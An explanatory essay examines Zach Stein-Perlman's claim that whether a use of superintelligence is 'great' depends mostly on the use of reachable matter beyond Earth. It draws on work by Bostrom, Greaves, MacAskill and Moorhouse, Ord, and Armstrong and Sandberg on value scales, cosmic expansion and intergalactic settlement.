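# What makes a use of superintelligence "great", and why the answer depends on most of the matter we can reach

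## The claim and the terms it uses

Most research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concerns whether people will be able to control it. A smaller body of work assumes they will and examines what those in control should do with it, and how much they would lose by choosing a use that is good but far from the best. In an August 2021 blog post, *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, Zach Stein-Perlman approached these questions through an imaginary bargain he called Earthly Utopia.

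Under the bargain's generous terms, human civilisation gets ten billion years on Earth, and almost everyone born in that time has a better life than anyone has had so far. Their lives have great learning, freedom, beauty and close relationships, and people live in harmony with nature. In exchange, "we may never use resources outside our solar system." This could mean that we are forbidden to use those resources, or only that we might never use them. The ban is the more natural reading, since otherwise we might give up nothing.

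Stein-Perlman thinks present-day elites, or almost any other group of people, would overwhelmingly prefer this to the status quo. He allows that wiser and better informed versions of ourselves might accept it too, but thinks they would more likely regard it as the greatest catastrophe ever. He reasons that if an astronomical number of wonderful planets is astronomically better than one, anyone who accepts it gives up nearly everything.

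A commenter objected that the scenario was unlikely, because most people who imagine humanity's future imagine it spreading into space. Stein-Perlman agreed that Earthly Utopia will not happen. He had meant it to show how ordinary values could prove disastrous in some circumstances. He did think two more mundane failures were possible. Leaders might make choices that look excellent by everyday standards but unintentionally rule out something much better, or the choices that would lead there might look so strange that nobody could build a consensus for them.

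### Superintelligence, alignment and expected value

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) use "superintelligence" to mean general AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and can bring about revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors. They assume it will arrive and work out what would follow. Such machines could replace almost all human labour, including research, and early versions might quickly build better ones, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Technology would then approach its physical limits much sooner than otherwise. An especially relevant result is that automated spacecraft could build copies of themselves from the material they find, opening up the resources of other stars without Earth having to supply each ship.

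An AI system is aligned, in the sense used here, if it does what its controller wants. The word carries no praise. A system that faithfully carries out a foolish or cruel instruction is aligned. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper of 2017, calls the technical side of this the control problem: how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. For Stein-Perlman a solution to it is necessary and not sufficient, because the controller must also want the right thing. He gives the chance of an overall success roughly as a product:

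P(success) = P(people survive until powerful AI) × P(that AI is aligned) × P(its use is great)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. With invented figures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.09. Making alignment certain would double it to 0.18, and so would raising the chance of a great use from 0.2 to 0.4. Stein-Perlman complains that people who worry about the long-term future have put much effort into alignment and little into the last factor.

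He uses "great" as a technical term. A use of superintelligence is great if its expected value is near-optimal, and a future is great if it involves a great use of superintelligence.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Earthly Utopia is certain and worth 1 unit, and the alternative is a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a million worlds as good as that one and a 99 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 10,000 units, so anyone who ranks options by expected value alone would choose it. Many people would choose Earthly Utopia, and some of them would say that ranking options by expected value alone is a mistake. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that an expected value also depends on which kind of probability is used: a person's own degrees of belief, the degrees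 of belief that the evidence supports, or objective chances.

Stein-Perlman takes the optimum to be about what people could expect to achieve, judged by our own standards, if they acted with care and wisdom, worked together and succeeded. This definition leaves open what is valuable, and it requires only what people could attain with good judgement, not perfect foresight. It has two odd consequences. Because the test is expected value, a great use could still turn out badly through bad luck, and the resulting future would technically count as great. Also, a future without superintelligence cannot be great, however good it is. Neither consequence weakens the argument much. In a separate note, *Value Is Binary*, Stein-Perlman applies "near-optimal" to the value of the future itself and gives a percentage for it.

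The "x-risk" in the post's title is existential risk, the risk of an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds it too crude to equate such a catastrophe with human extinction, as many readers will. Extinction will come eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, and it need not be a disaster if humanity's successors are just as intelligent and sentient. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be about as bad as extinction, even though people would survive it. So she also considers broader definitions, including one that counts any event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that a "large fraction" might be 90 per cent, though 50 would also be reasonable.

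Stein-Perlman needs this broader kind of definition. Signing up to Earthly Utopia kills nobody and improves nearly every life on Earth, but in the example above it cuts the expected value of the future from 10,000 units to 1. He believes that if people survive and build powerful aligned AI, the future will almost certainly be wonderful by "provincial human standards", but that most such futures are existential catastrophes.

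### The claim as an argument

The post's central claim, stated in one sentence, is that under reasonable assumptions about ethics and the facts, whether a future is great depends almost entirely on what people eventually do with most of the matter they can reach, while the near future and the fate of Earth hardly count. Stein-Perlman says that he makes such assumptions and that some of his conclusions hold without them, but he doesn't list the assumptions or those conclusions.

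The five premises below are a reconstruction and not his own list. Together they seem to be what the claim requires.

1. Most of the matter that people could ever use lies far from Earth.
2. Value grows with the amount of matter that people use well, and goes on growing at the largest scales.
3. Distance in time or space does not make a benefit count for less.
4. Choices about superintelligence can settle what happens in the distant future.
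5. Nobody and nothing else would supply the same value if people failed to.

The first is a matter of physics and engineering. Stein-Perlman asserts it in a footnote, writing that almost all the resources eventually available to us involve colonising the universe. The self-replicating spacecraft that Bostrom and colleagues describe would let us use that distant matter.

The claim that value keeps growing with resources is the part of the argument most open to challenge. It appears in the post only in the conditional remark about wonderful planets. In *Value Is Binary*, Stein-Perlman explicitly assumes that value is roughly linear in the resources available once technology has matured, so twice the resources, used equally well, give about twice the value. He notes that those who would reject this assumption include anyone who thinks that goods on an astronomical scale are not astronomically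 better than goods on the scale of Earth, and anyone who thinks that some plausible harm on Earth would be worse than those vast goods are good. Neither group is small or eccentric. The first includes anyone who thinks that ten billion superb years on Earth already contain most of what is worth having.

People disagree less about whether distance in space matters morally than about whether distance in time does. Greaves denies that it would be an existential catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable while people, or successors like them, flourished on other planets, since "physical location has no intrinsic moral importance". The disagreement about time affects policy. Bostrom notes that almost 1 per cent of the human population dies each year. If superintelligence had a good chance of sharply cutting the death rate, even a modest change in its arrival date could matter a great deal to someone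 who gives strong priority to people now alive. For someone who weighs all times and all people equally, an earlier start to the benefits is not clearly significant, and reducing existential risk looks like the better aim.

The fourth premise connects the distant matter to a decision that someone might soon face. Stein-Perlman defends it by imagining an observer, intelligent but not omniscient, who keeps a running forecast of the far future of Earth and everything that originates there. For nearly all of history, he argues, almost no event would have changed that forecast noticeably. In the last century a few events did, because they changed the risk of extinction. Superintelligence could change the forecast much more by making it possible to lock in a narrow class of futures, on purpose or by accident. If he is wrong about that, most of the value may still lie far away, but no present use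 of superintelligence does much to secure or lose it, and calling a use "great" tells us little.

The last assumption concerns substitutes. If another civilisation would occupy the same region of space and use it just as well, little value would be lost if humans left it alone. Aliens who live elsewhere and never interact with us are a different case. Greaves excludes their pleasures from the value of humanity's future because they would have them whatever happened to us. Stein-Perlman mentions acausal trade as a possible source of value that need not depend on colonising the universe well. In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate or affect one another still cooperate, because each reasons about what the other would do. He calls it conceivable, and politically even harder than settling space.

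Simple arithmetic connects the first three premises. Let perfect use of all reachable matter be worth 1, let value be proportional to matter well used, and let *s* be Earth's share of that matter. A future that uses Earth perfectly and wastes everything else is worth *s*, while one that wastes Earth and uses everything else perfectly is worth 1 − *s*. If *s* were, for illustration, one in a million, the first future would be worth 0.000001 and the second 0.999999. On any sensible reading of "near-optimal", only the second qualifies. By the same reasoning, the near future contributes little, since the first century is only one part in a hundred million of even Earthly Utopia's ten billion years.

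What people do in the next few years still matters. The arithmetic concerns where the value is, and the decisions that determine it may come much earlier. Stein-Perlman expects success or failure to be mostly determined before the intelligence explosion, by the organisations in power and the ideas that are influential at that point. In his view, those decisions matter because of their effects on everything that follows, and very little because of the comfort or hardship they bring at the time.

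### The standing of the post

The post now carries the note "No longer endorsed". Stein-Perlman gives no reason and does not say whether he has given up the definitions, the claim about matter, the political forecasts or only the way he put things. When he published the post, he said he was confident about the problem but not about specific failures or solutions. Two days later he told a commenter that he expected to revise it because he should have written more about concrete failure scenarios. Treating either remark as the explanation would be a guess. His authority is therefore little reason to accept or reject the definition, which has to be judged on its arguments.

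Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) builds on a similar thesis, that without serious and coordinated efforts to promote the best overall outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value that people could achieve. The essay also cautions that a target hard to hit by accident may be easy to hit on purpose. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were aiming at flight. Stein-Perlman's pessimism therefore also depends on the claim that few people with influence want what is best or will come to want it.

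### Bostrom's political problem

Besides the control problem, Bostrom describes a "political problem" of how to bring about a situation in which the people or institutions that AI empowers "use it in ways that promote the common good." Stein-Perlman presents his own "governance problem", getting the controller of a superintelligence to use it near-optimally, as a sharper version of the same problem. But a government that used superintelligence to deliver Earthly Utopia would have failed almost completely by Stein-Perlman's standard, even though it would have promoted the common good about as thoroughly as any government could. Judged by the common good, it would also matter enormously whether Google, the United States or North Korea developed superintelligence first. Stein-Perlman writes that this makes no major difference to the chance of success, since none of them currently wants what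 is optimal.

If Earth contributes one part in a million of the total, a controller could also treat everyone now alive badly and still come very close to the optimum by using the rest of the matter superbly. Anyone who thinks such treatment is wrong in itself, whatever its effect on the total, has to add that as a separate moral principle.

Stein-Perlman supposes that Bostrom chose the looser wording for simplicity and to make the idea easier for newcomers. Another possible reason is that Bostrom and colleagues, in their work on policy, look for aims that people with different moral and political commitments could share, and decline to argue for any one ethical theory. People who disagree about what the best future would contain can often still agree that a given use of AI serves the common good, but they cannot agree that it is near-optimal until they have settled much of their disagreement.

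## How close to the best counts as great

To call a use of superintelligence near-optimal, we need to know what the optimum is and how far below it a use may fall. Stein-Perlman sets the optimum at roughly the expected value we would achieve if we were "thoughtful, wise, coordinated, and successful, by our standards", but he gives no figure for how close a use must come. Other writers have proposed figures, and two of them have also developed a way to measure futures that makes such figures meaningful.

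### Wise people in our place

The word "coordinated" means that the standard is what people could do if they cooperated, even if real politics would not allow it. For example, a state that controls a superintelligence might have bound itself by treaty to a short list of modest uses. Even if it picks the best of them and carries it out flawlessly, the result can still fall far short of great. Stein-Perlman's list of ways to fail includes such cases, where formal or informal constraints mean that the best politically feasible use is not great.

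"Successful" is harder to interpret, because an expected value already averages over success and failure, so it is odd to assume success before taking the average. Suppose the wisest available plan has a 70 per cent chance of producing a superb future, worth 1, and a 30 per cent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.7. If the benchmark is what wise people get when their plan works, it is 1, and even the wisest plan falls well short of it, so no use of superintelligence is great. If the benchmark is the expected value of the wisest plan, it is 0.7, and the plan meets it. Stein-Perlman believes some uses would be near-optimal, so the second reading fits his view better. "Successful" then means something like competent, in that people carry out what they set out to do and the only risks left are those that nobody could have removed.

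Greatness belongs to the choice, not its result, so a lucky result doesn't make a bad choice great. A ruler who picks at random among a thousand uses, one of them superb and the rest worthless, has made a choice with an expected value of 0.001. If the superb one comes up, the future will be as good as anyone could wish but still not "great". This is an awkward way to describe history, but it suits people deciding how to use a superintelligence, who must choose before they know the result.

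The definition excludes every future without superintelligence. Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that unmodified people who never built superintelligence would do drastically worse than a friendly superintelligence could. If he is right, the definition leaves out little of value, but if a society could do almost as well without superintelligence, it leaves out futures that Stein-Perlman would have good reason to want.

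Stein-Perlman's phrase "by our standards" has to mean the standards we would hold after much more thought, because he counts an outcome as a failure when wiser versions of ourselves would strongly disapprove of it. If the phrase meant the opinions people now hold, Earthly Utopia might well pass, since he thinks almost any group alive today would accept it. But Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* argues that any utopia we designed today would look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants.

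In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, MacAskill (2025) interprets "best" in a similar way that doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral facts. Someone who believes in such facts can take "best" to mean best according to those facts, and someone who doesn't can take it to mean what they would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. In either case, we know very little about what the best feasible futures would look like, and MacAskill thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea.

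### A scale made of gambles

We can measure other futures against the best one without being able to describe it, as long as we can judge the value of having some chance of it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), one of the essays in the series, uses this idea to build a scale. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has a value of 0. A best feasible future, one as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future has a value of more than 0.5.

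The two fixed points work like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Once they are in place, gambles between them supply all the numbers in between. To find the value of some future *F*, we ask how likely a best feasible future would have to be for a gamble on it, with extinction as the other outcome, to be exactly as good as having *F* for certain:

v(*F*) = *p*, if *F* for certain is as good as a chance *p* of a best feasible future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction

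A future is worth more than 0.5, and counts as mostly-great, if having it for certain is better than a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. It counts as near-best if it is at least as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A future can also score below zero. A terrible future scores −1 if a 50–50 gamble between it and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

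For this to work, a moral view has to meet four conditions, which Moorhouse and MacAskill take from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. (A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.)
- *Transitivity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
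- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third possibility into two prospects, at the same odds, does not reverse their order.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had one person's preferences in mind, but Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the conditions to an impartial ranking of how good prospects are. That ranking need not settle what anyone should do. A person may think a gamble is better than a guaranteed future, and hope that we face the gamble, but still think it very wrong to impose such a risk on everyone else.

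The scale covers gambles as well as settled outcomes, so it can also score a *use* of superintelligence. A use with a 92 per cent chance of leading to a best feasible future and an 8 per cent chance of leading to extinction scores 0.92, although the future that follows will score either 1 or 0. Stein-Perlman's "great" refers to the score of the use, whereas "near-best" and "mostly-great" normally describe the future we end up with.

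### Where common-sense utopia falls

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Unlike Earthly Utopia, it allows anyone to settle space, although Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as limited to our solar system when they work out its value.

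*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of their essay, offers a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Extinction is probably delayed so that the early deaths of people now alive don't decide the choice. Most readers will prefer the certain utopia, so they value it at more than 0.1. If they would still prefer it to a gamble at even odds, they value it at more than 0.5. If they switch to the gamble only when the chance of the best future reaches 80 per cent, they value common-sense utopia at 0.8, which makes it mostly-great but not near-best.

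The answer is very different on a linear view, where twice the resources, used equally well, give twice the value. About 10²² stars are within reach, according to MacAskill's series. If common-sense utopia made perfect use of one star and left the rest empty, it would score about 10⁻²². On this view, a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction would score 10⁻⁵, about 10¹⁷ times as high.

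Moorhouse and MacAskill use both kinds of figure in an illustration where common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two moral views that cap value and 0.0001 on one that doesn't. The 0.0001 only stands in for some very small number. Taken literally, it would make the utopia about ten times as good as the gamble in the last paragraph, but they say that linear views vastly prefer such a gamble.

They grant that intuition strongly favours the utopia when the best future has only a 10 per cent chance, but conclude that this intuition is mistaken, mainly because they think a future would score highly on few plausible moral views unless people deliberately aimed at the best. The scale doesn't establish that the intuition is mistaken. Readers who would refuse the gamble even after hearing the arguments hold a moral view on which common-sense utopia scores well, and have not misunderstood the numbers.

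### Two classes or a continuum

Stein-Perlman sorts futures into those that are great and those that are not. A year earlier, Harling (2020) drew a similar line in *Good v. Optimal Futures*. He thought that futures we would call good differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and he called the best ones "optimal". If so, perhaps we should work to make a very good future likely instead of making a merely good one more likely. Harling allows that this reasoning may be flawed, and that even if it is sound, it may change only our reasons for acting and not what we do.

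One reader objected that the value of the future is a continuous quantity, so that a future which is exactly optimal has no chance of happening. He suggested "great" as a better word, but added that some great futures would probably be orders of magnitude better than other great ones. Widening the top class to include everything within some small distance of the optimum doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone can always ask why the line isn't at twice that distance, or three times. He thought two classes would make sense if probable futures bunched together at two levels of value with little in between, and he offered a model for checking whether they do:

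value = resources × values × efficiency

"Resources" is how much matter, space and time people have, "values" is how good their ideas are for using it, and "efficiency" is how well they carry those ideas out. The reader thought resources might well cluster, since a civilisation either spreads through space or stays near home, but he was unsure about the other two. Harling conceded he could have done more to justify having only two classes. He thought values would be the limiting factor, because strong pressures push people to use more resources more efficiently, and he was less confident that anything pushes them towards the best values.

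Suppose a civilisation that stays at home has 10⁻²² of the resources, one that spreads has all of them, and the model's other two terms each lie between 0.1 and 1. Every future at home is then worth at most 10⁻²², while every future in space is worth at least 0.01, a gap large enough to justify treating them as two classes. Among the futures in space, however, value runs smoothly from 0.01 to 1, with no obvious point where greatness begins. For those who accept a linear view, Stein-Perlman's line between Earth and the rest of the universe is therefore much easier to defend than any particular line between near-optimal and not quite near-optimal.

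Soares and Rob Bensinger used seven classes in 2022. In the table below, "the region" means everything we could reach before the expansion of the universe or the defended borders of an alien civilisation stopped us.

| Class | Outcomes in it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 per cent of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with computers that run glorious, merely human civilisations |
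| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but not among the worst outcomes |
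| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Strong Utopia is the closest of these to "great", and its bar is a little higher than the 0.9 for a near-best future. If the two schemes measure potential in the same way, a future that kept 92 per cent of its potential would be near-best but only a Weak Utopia. Earthly Utopia is an example of a "pretty good" future in Stein-Perlman's post, but Soares and Bensinger's Pretty Good requires something about as valuable as a whole region full of happy people. On a linear view, ten billion superb years in one solar system are worth far less than that, so Earthly Utopia counts as Conscious Meh.

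Moorhouse and MacAskill keep the continuous scale and use their thresholds only as convenient markers, attaching no special significance to 0.5. Going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, although only the second change crosses the 0.5 threshold. An example from MacAskill shows how counting only great futures could miss large gains in value. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and every future in which we survive scores 0.1. The expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk to our survival would raise it to 0.10, and so would raising the score of the surviving futures from 0.1 to 0.125. Either change would increase expected value by a quarter without producing any mostly-great futures.

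Aiming at a threshold can also lead to bad choices. A policy that gives a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 0.95, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.095. That is less than a quarter of the expected value of a policy that reliably gives a future worth 0.4, even though only the risky policy could produce a near-best future. In an online discussion in April 2026, Moorhouse agreed that this is a reasonable worry, and gave the example of massively centralising power and then hoping that whoever holds it decides well. He regards making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and would drop it where it does that badly. He hopes that people who aim at great futures and people who want steady improvements will mostly favour the same policies, but a reader pointed out that they sometimes won't. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus has described cases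 where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

Stein-Perlman's official definition largely avoids this problem, because it applies to the expected value of a use rather than the chance of a great outcome. If the reliable policy were the best available, it would be great and the risky one would not. The problem returns only when people treat all uses below the threshold as equal failures, so that a use worth 0.6 of the optimum counts as no better than one worth 0.001.

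### What the numbers leave open

The top of Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale is a percentile, which requires a probability distribution over everything that might happen, and nobody has one. In notes to the version of the essay in MacAskill's series, they choose the distribution of an observer who is much better informed than we are but still can't predict chaotic processes. They don't use each reader's own distribution because a reader could then never discover that they had been wrong about how good a best feasible future is. They also want to keep the top of the scale fixed. Otherwise any action that improved every possible future would raise the top by the same amount, and we would get no closer to it. This is a sensible definition, but we can still only guess at the number.

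The guess can matter a great deal. Suppose that one future in 1,000 puts most reachable matter to superb use. The 99.99th percentile then falls among those futures, and on a linear view common-sense utopia scores close to zero. If only one in 100,000 does, the 99.99th percentile falls below them, perhaps among futures hardly larger than common-sense utopia, which might then score close to 1. The score changes even though the utopia and the moral view stay the same. Stein-Perlman's benchmark avoids this problem because it concerns what wise people would achieve, however unlikely people are to be wise, but it is much vaguer.

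Other difficulties come from moral views that don't fit the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness "a very substantive assumption", and many thoughtful people would reject it. Someone might think that a future of religious contemplation and a future of scientific exploration are both magnificent, but that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If offered a choice between the contemplative future and a gamble on a best feasible future, they might prefer the contemplative future when the chance of the best is below 20 per cent, prefer the gamble when it is above 70 per cent, and have no verdict in between. The contemplative future then has no single score, and we cannot say whether it is mostly-great. This need not rule out numbers altogether, since Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow a form of measurement. Other people reject the idea that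 outcomes are good or bad from an impartial point of view, so the scale doesn't apply to their views at all.

MacAskill also leaves aside whether a future must come about justly or legitimately to be great. Suppose two identical civilisations fill the reachable universe, one founded by agreement and the other by a coup. If only the result counts, they are equally good. Anyone who thinks the coup makes the second future worse must either count its history as part of the outcome or treat legitimacy as a separate moral constraint.

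The scale is perhaps most misleading at the bottom. Extinction scores 0, but a future that scores 0.00001 need not be barren or grey, as Moorhouse said in the April 2026 discussion. Our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. So might a common-sense utopia, even though it would be much better than the world we have. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

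Describing the utopia more warmly corrects the picture but doesn't change how the utopia compares with gambles. If common-sense utopia really scores 0.00001, then a gamble with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, has twice its expected value. Moorhouse is sympathetic to people who find such gambles fanatical, and he points out that they can accept the score and still deny that the plan with the highest expected value is the right one.

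## How much matter can be reached, and what it could support

Stein-Perlman's claim starts from the physical premise that most of the matter people could ever use lies far from Earth. How much they could use depends on the expansion of space, how fast a spacecraft can travel, and what a civilisation could do with the matter once it arrived. Cosmologists understand the expansion fairly well, but nobody has much evidence about what an advanced civilisation could do.

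### Why there is a limit

Distant galaxies are moving away from us and from one another because the space between them is growing. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and small groups of galaxies together against this expansion, so the Solar System doesn't grow. Neither does the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that include our own, but everything beyond it is receding.

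The expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it were slowing down, a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy. The usual explanation for the speeding up is dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that fills all of space. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy will eventually make all very large distances double every 12 billion years.

To see why this limits travel, imagine a map that shows where every galaxy is today. Light always covers one light year per year, but as space stretches, a year's travel takes it across less and less of the map. If *a*(*t*) is the size of space at time *t* compared with its size now, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance on today's map that light can ever cover is

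*D* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from now to the infinite future

If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the previous 12 billion. However long it travelled, it would never get past 17.3 billion light years. Ord's figure for the real universe is slightly lower, 16.5 billion, because the expansion rate is currently somewhat higher than it will be in the long run.

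Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe, and we cannot influence anything outside it. We can see much further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light from those regions left when they were far closer to us. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the affectable universe holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe. It still contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, though about three galaxies move out of reach each year.

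Most travellers would arrive while stars are still burning. Ord calculates that, at a constant speed close to that of light, they would reach half of these galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. After about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to travel from the Local Group to any other group of galaxies.

### Six hours of sunlight

Light can cross those distances, but building anything at the other end would take machines. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that machines could make the same journeys and that one star could supply the energy to launch them. They are mainly interested in why we see no aliens, which is harder to explain if civilisations in other galaxies could have reached us. They assume that humanity wants to settle the whole reachable universe and calculate what that would require.

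The payload is a self-copying machine that can also build other things. A conservative design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes. Living things do something similar at a much smaller size. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, including the machine's artificial intelligence and its manipulator arms, and keep 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

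The payload carries a rocket to stop itself when it arrives, and the faster it travels, the better the rocket has to be. The paper considers a fission rocket for a launch at half the speed of light, with a launch weight of 35 tonnes, a fusion rocket for 80 per cent, at 15 tonnes, and an antimatter rocket for 99 per cent, at 5 kilograms. The fastest probe is also the lightest because antimatter fuel releases so much energy per gram.

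Some probes will hit dust on the way. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of about a billionth of a gram would strike with the energy of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 of the fastest probes to each galaxy, expecting one to arrive. The slower fleets need only two per galaxy.

The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from the planet Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power throws rock into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost. Over five years, factories turn half of the rock into thin mirrors and place them in orbit, where they collect more sunlight and beam power back for more digging. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and because the growth is exponential, most of it disappears in the last four years. The mirrors could cover a sphere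 around the Sun at Mercury's distance with the equivalent of a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes. If the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, and the guns turn half of that into motion, a sixth of the Sun's output goes into the probes. The fusion fleet needs the most energy, 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the launch takes

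1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours

The table gives the results for all three fleets. It converts their distances from parsecs to light years and measures them on today's map.

| Launch speed | Rocket for stopping | Furthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies reached | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 4.0 | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 30 minutes |
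| 80% | Fusion | 7.6 | 7.62 × 10⁸ | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 | 4.13 × 10⁹ | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With the 500-tonne payload, the fusion fleet would need 11,400 years of sunlight instead of six hours, which is still very little compared with a journey of billions of years. On arrival, each payload could build its own collectors and launch copies to the other stars in its galaxy, so two or three generations of machines could reach nearly every star.

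### How much of this could be built

Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering, looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly achieve. To separate the plausible from the merely possible, they assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, which supports the 30-gram payload. They also assume that machines will be able to perform any task that can be performed, which supports the dismantling of Mercury. They acknowledge that we cannot currently build self-copying machines, engineer on the scale of planets, or fly spacecraft near the speed of light.

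They consider dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable parts of the design. In their formulas, the number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with the amount of dust. They estimate about 31 for the fastest fleet, which they round up to 40. Ten times as much dust would raise the 31 to the tenth power, roughly 7 × 10¹⁴, and launching that many probes would use about five billion years of sunlight. Slower probes are much less exposed, because only larger and rarer specks can destroy them. With ten times as much dust, they would need at most about a thousand probes per galaxy. Dust is also thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so the fleet might first have to travel to staging points outside our galaxy.

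The fission rocket is supposed to reach 90 per cent of its theoretical efficiency, but existing reactor designs could reach only a little over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the same rocket equation gives a launch weight of about 3,500 tonnes instead of about 31, and a launch time of roughly two days instead of half an hour. So the design is sensitive to its assumptions, but an efficiency of 50 per cent would not make the project impossible.

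Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gives such theoretical work less weight than practical evidence, such as the Voyager probes, which have left the Solar System. He still thinks it would be too sceptical to treat travel between galaxies as close to impossible. Ord points out that a craft would have to survive for millions of years in intergalactic space and still be able to slow down and found an outpost, which he thinks would be especially hard with human passengers. We know from Voyager that we can send a machine out of the Solar System, but not that one could do this, and nobody has ever sent one that could build a copy of itself.

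### Why the counts differ

Ord's figure of 20 billion galaxies is compatible with the 116 million that Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest fleet would reach. Ord counts every galaxy that light could reach. A craft that maintained half the speed of light would get half as far and so reach an eighth of the volume, which reduces his unrounded figure of 17.5 billion galaxies to about 2.2 billion. But Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of space slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. This slowing halves the distance again and leaves about 260 million galaxies.

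The rest of the gap comes from which galaxies they count. Armstrong and Sandberg take their figure from Gott, Jurić and colleagues. Their paper, *A Map of the Universe*, counts only galaxies above a certain brightness, slightly below the Milky Way's. Ord includes fainter ones and finds about twice as many in the same volume. The same two differences explain why even the fastest fleet reaches 4 billion galaxies rather than 17.5 billion.

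A faint galaxy may have very few stars, so stars are a better unit than galaxies. Gott and colleagues suggest a density of 5 × 10⁹ stars per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years) and put the limit of reach at 4,740 megaparsecs, which gives about 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars. That is near the bottom of Ord's range. The top of his range, 10²³, is hard to believe because he gives the average star half the mass of the Sun. That many stars would weigh 10⁵³ kilograms, which is his estimate for all the mass and energy in the affectable universe, including dark energy. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a lower total, about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. Bostrom's is lower still, between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, according to an EA Forum article on how many people might ever live.

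### From stars to lives

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turns stars into human lives by supposing that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, each planet has room for 10¹⁶ lives. With 10²⁰ stars, the total is

10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10³⁵ lives

He regards this as a considerable underestimate, since a civilisation could take apart uninhabitable planets and build habitats in space out of the material.

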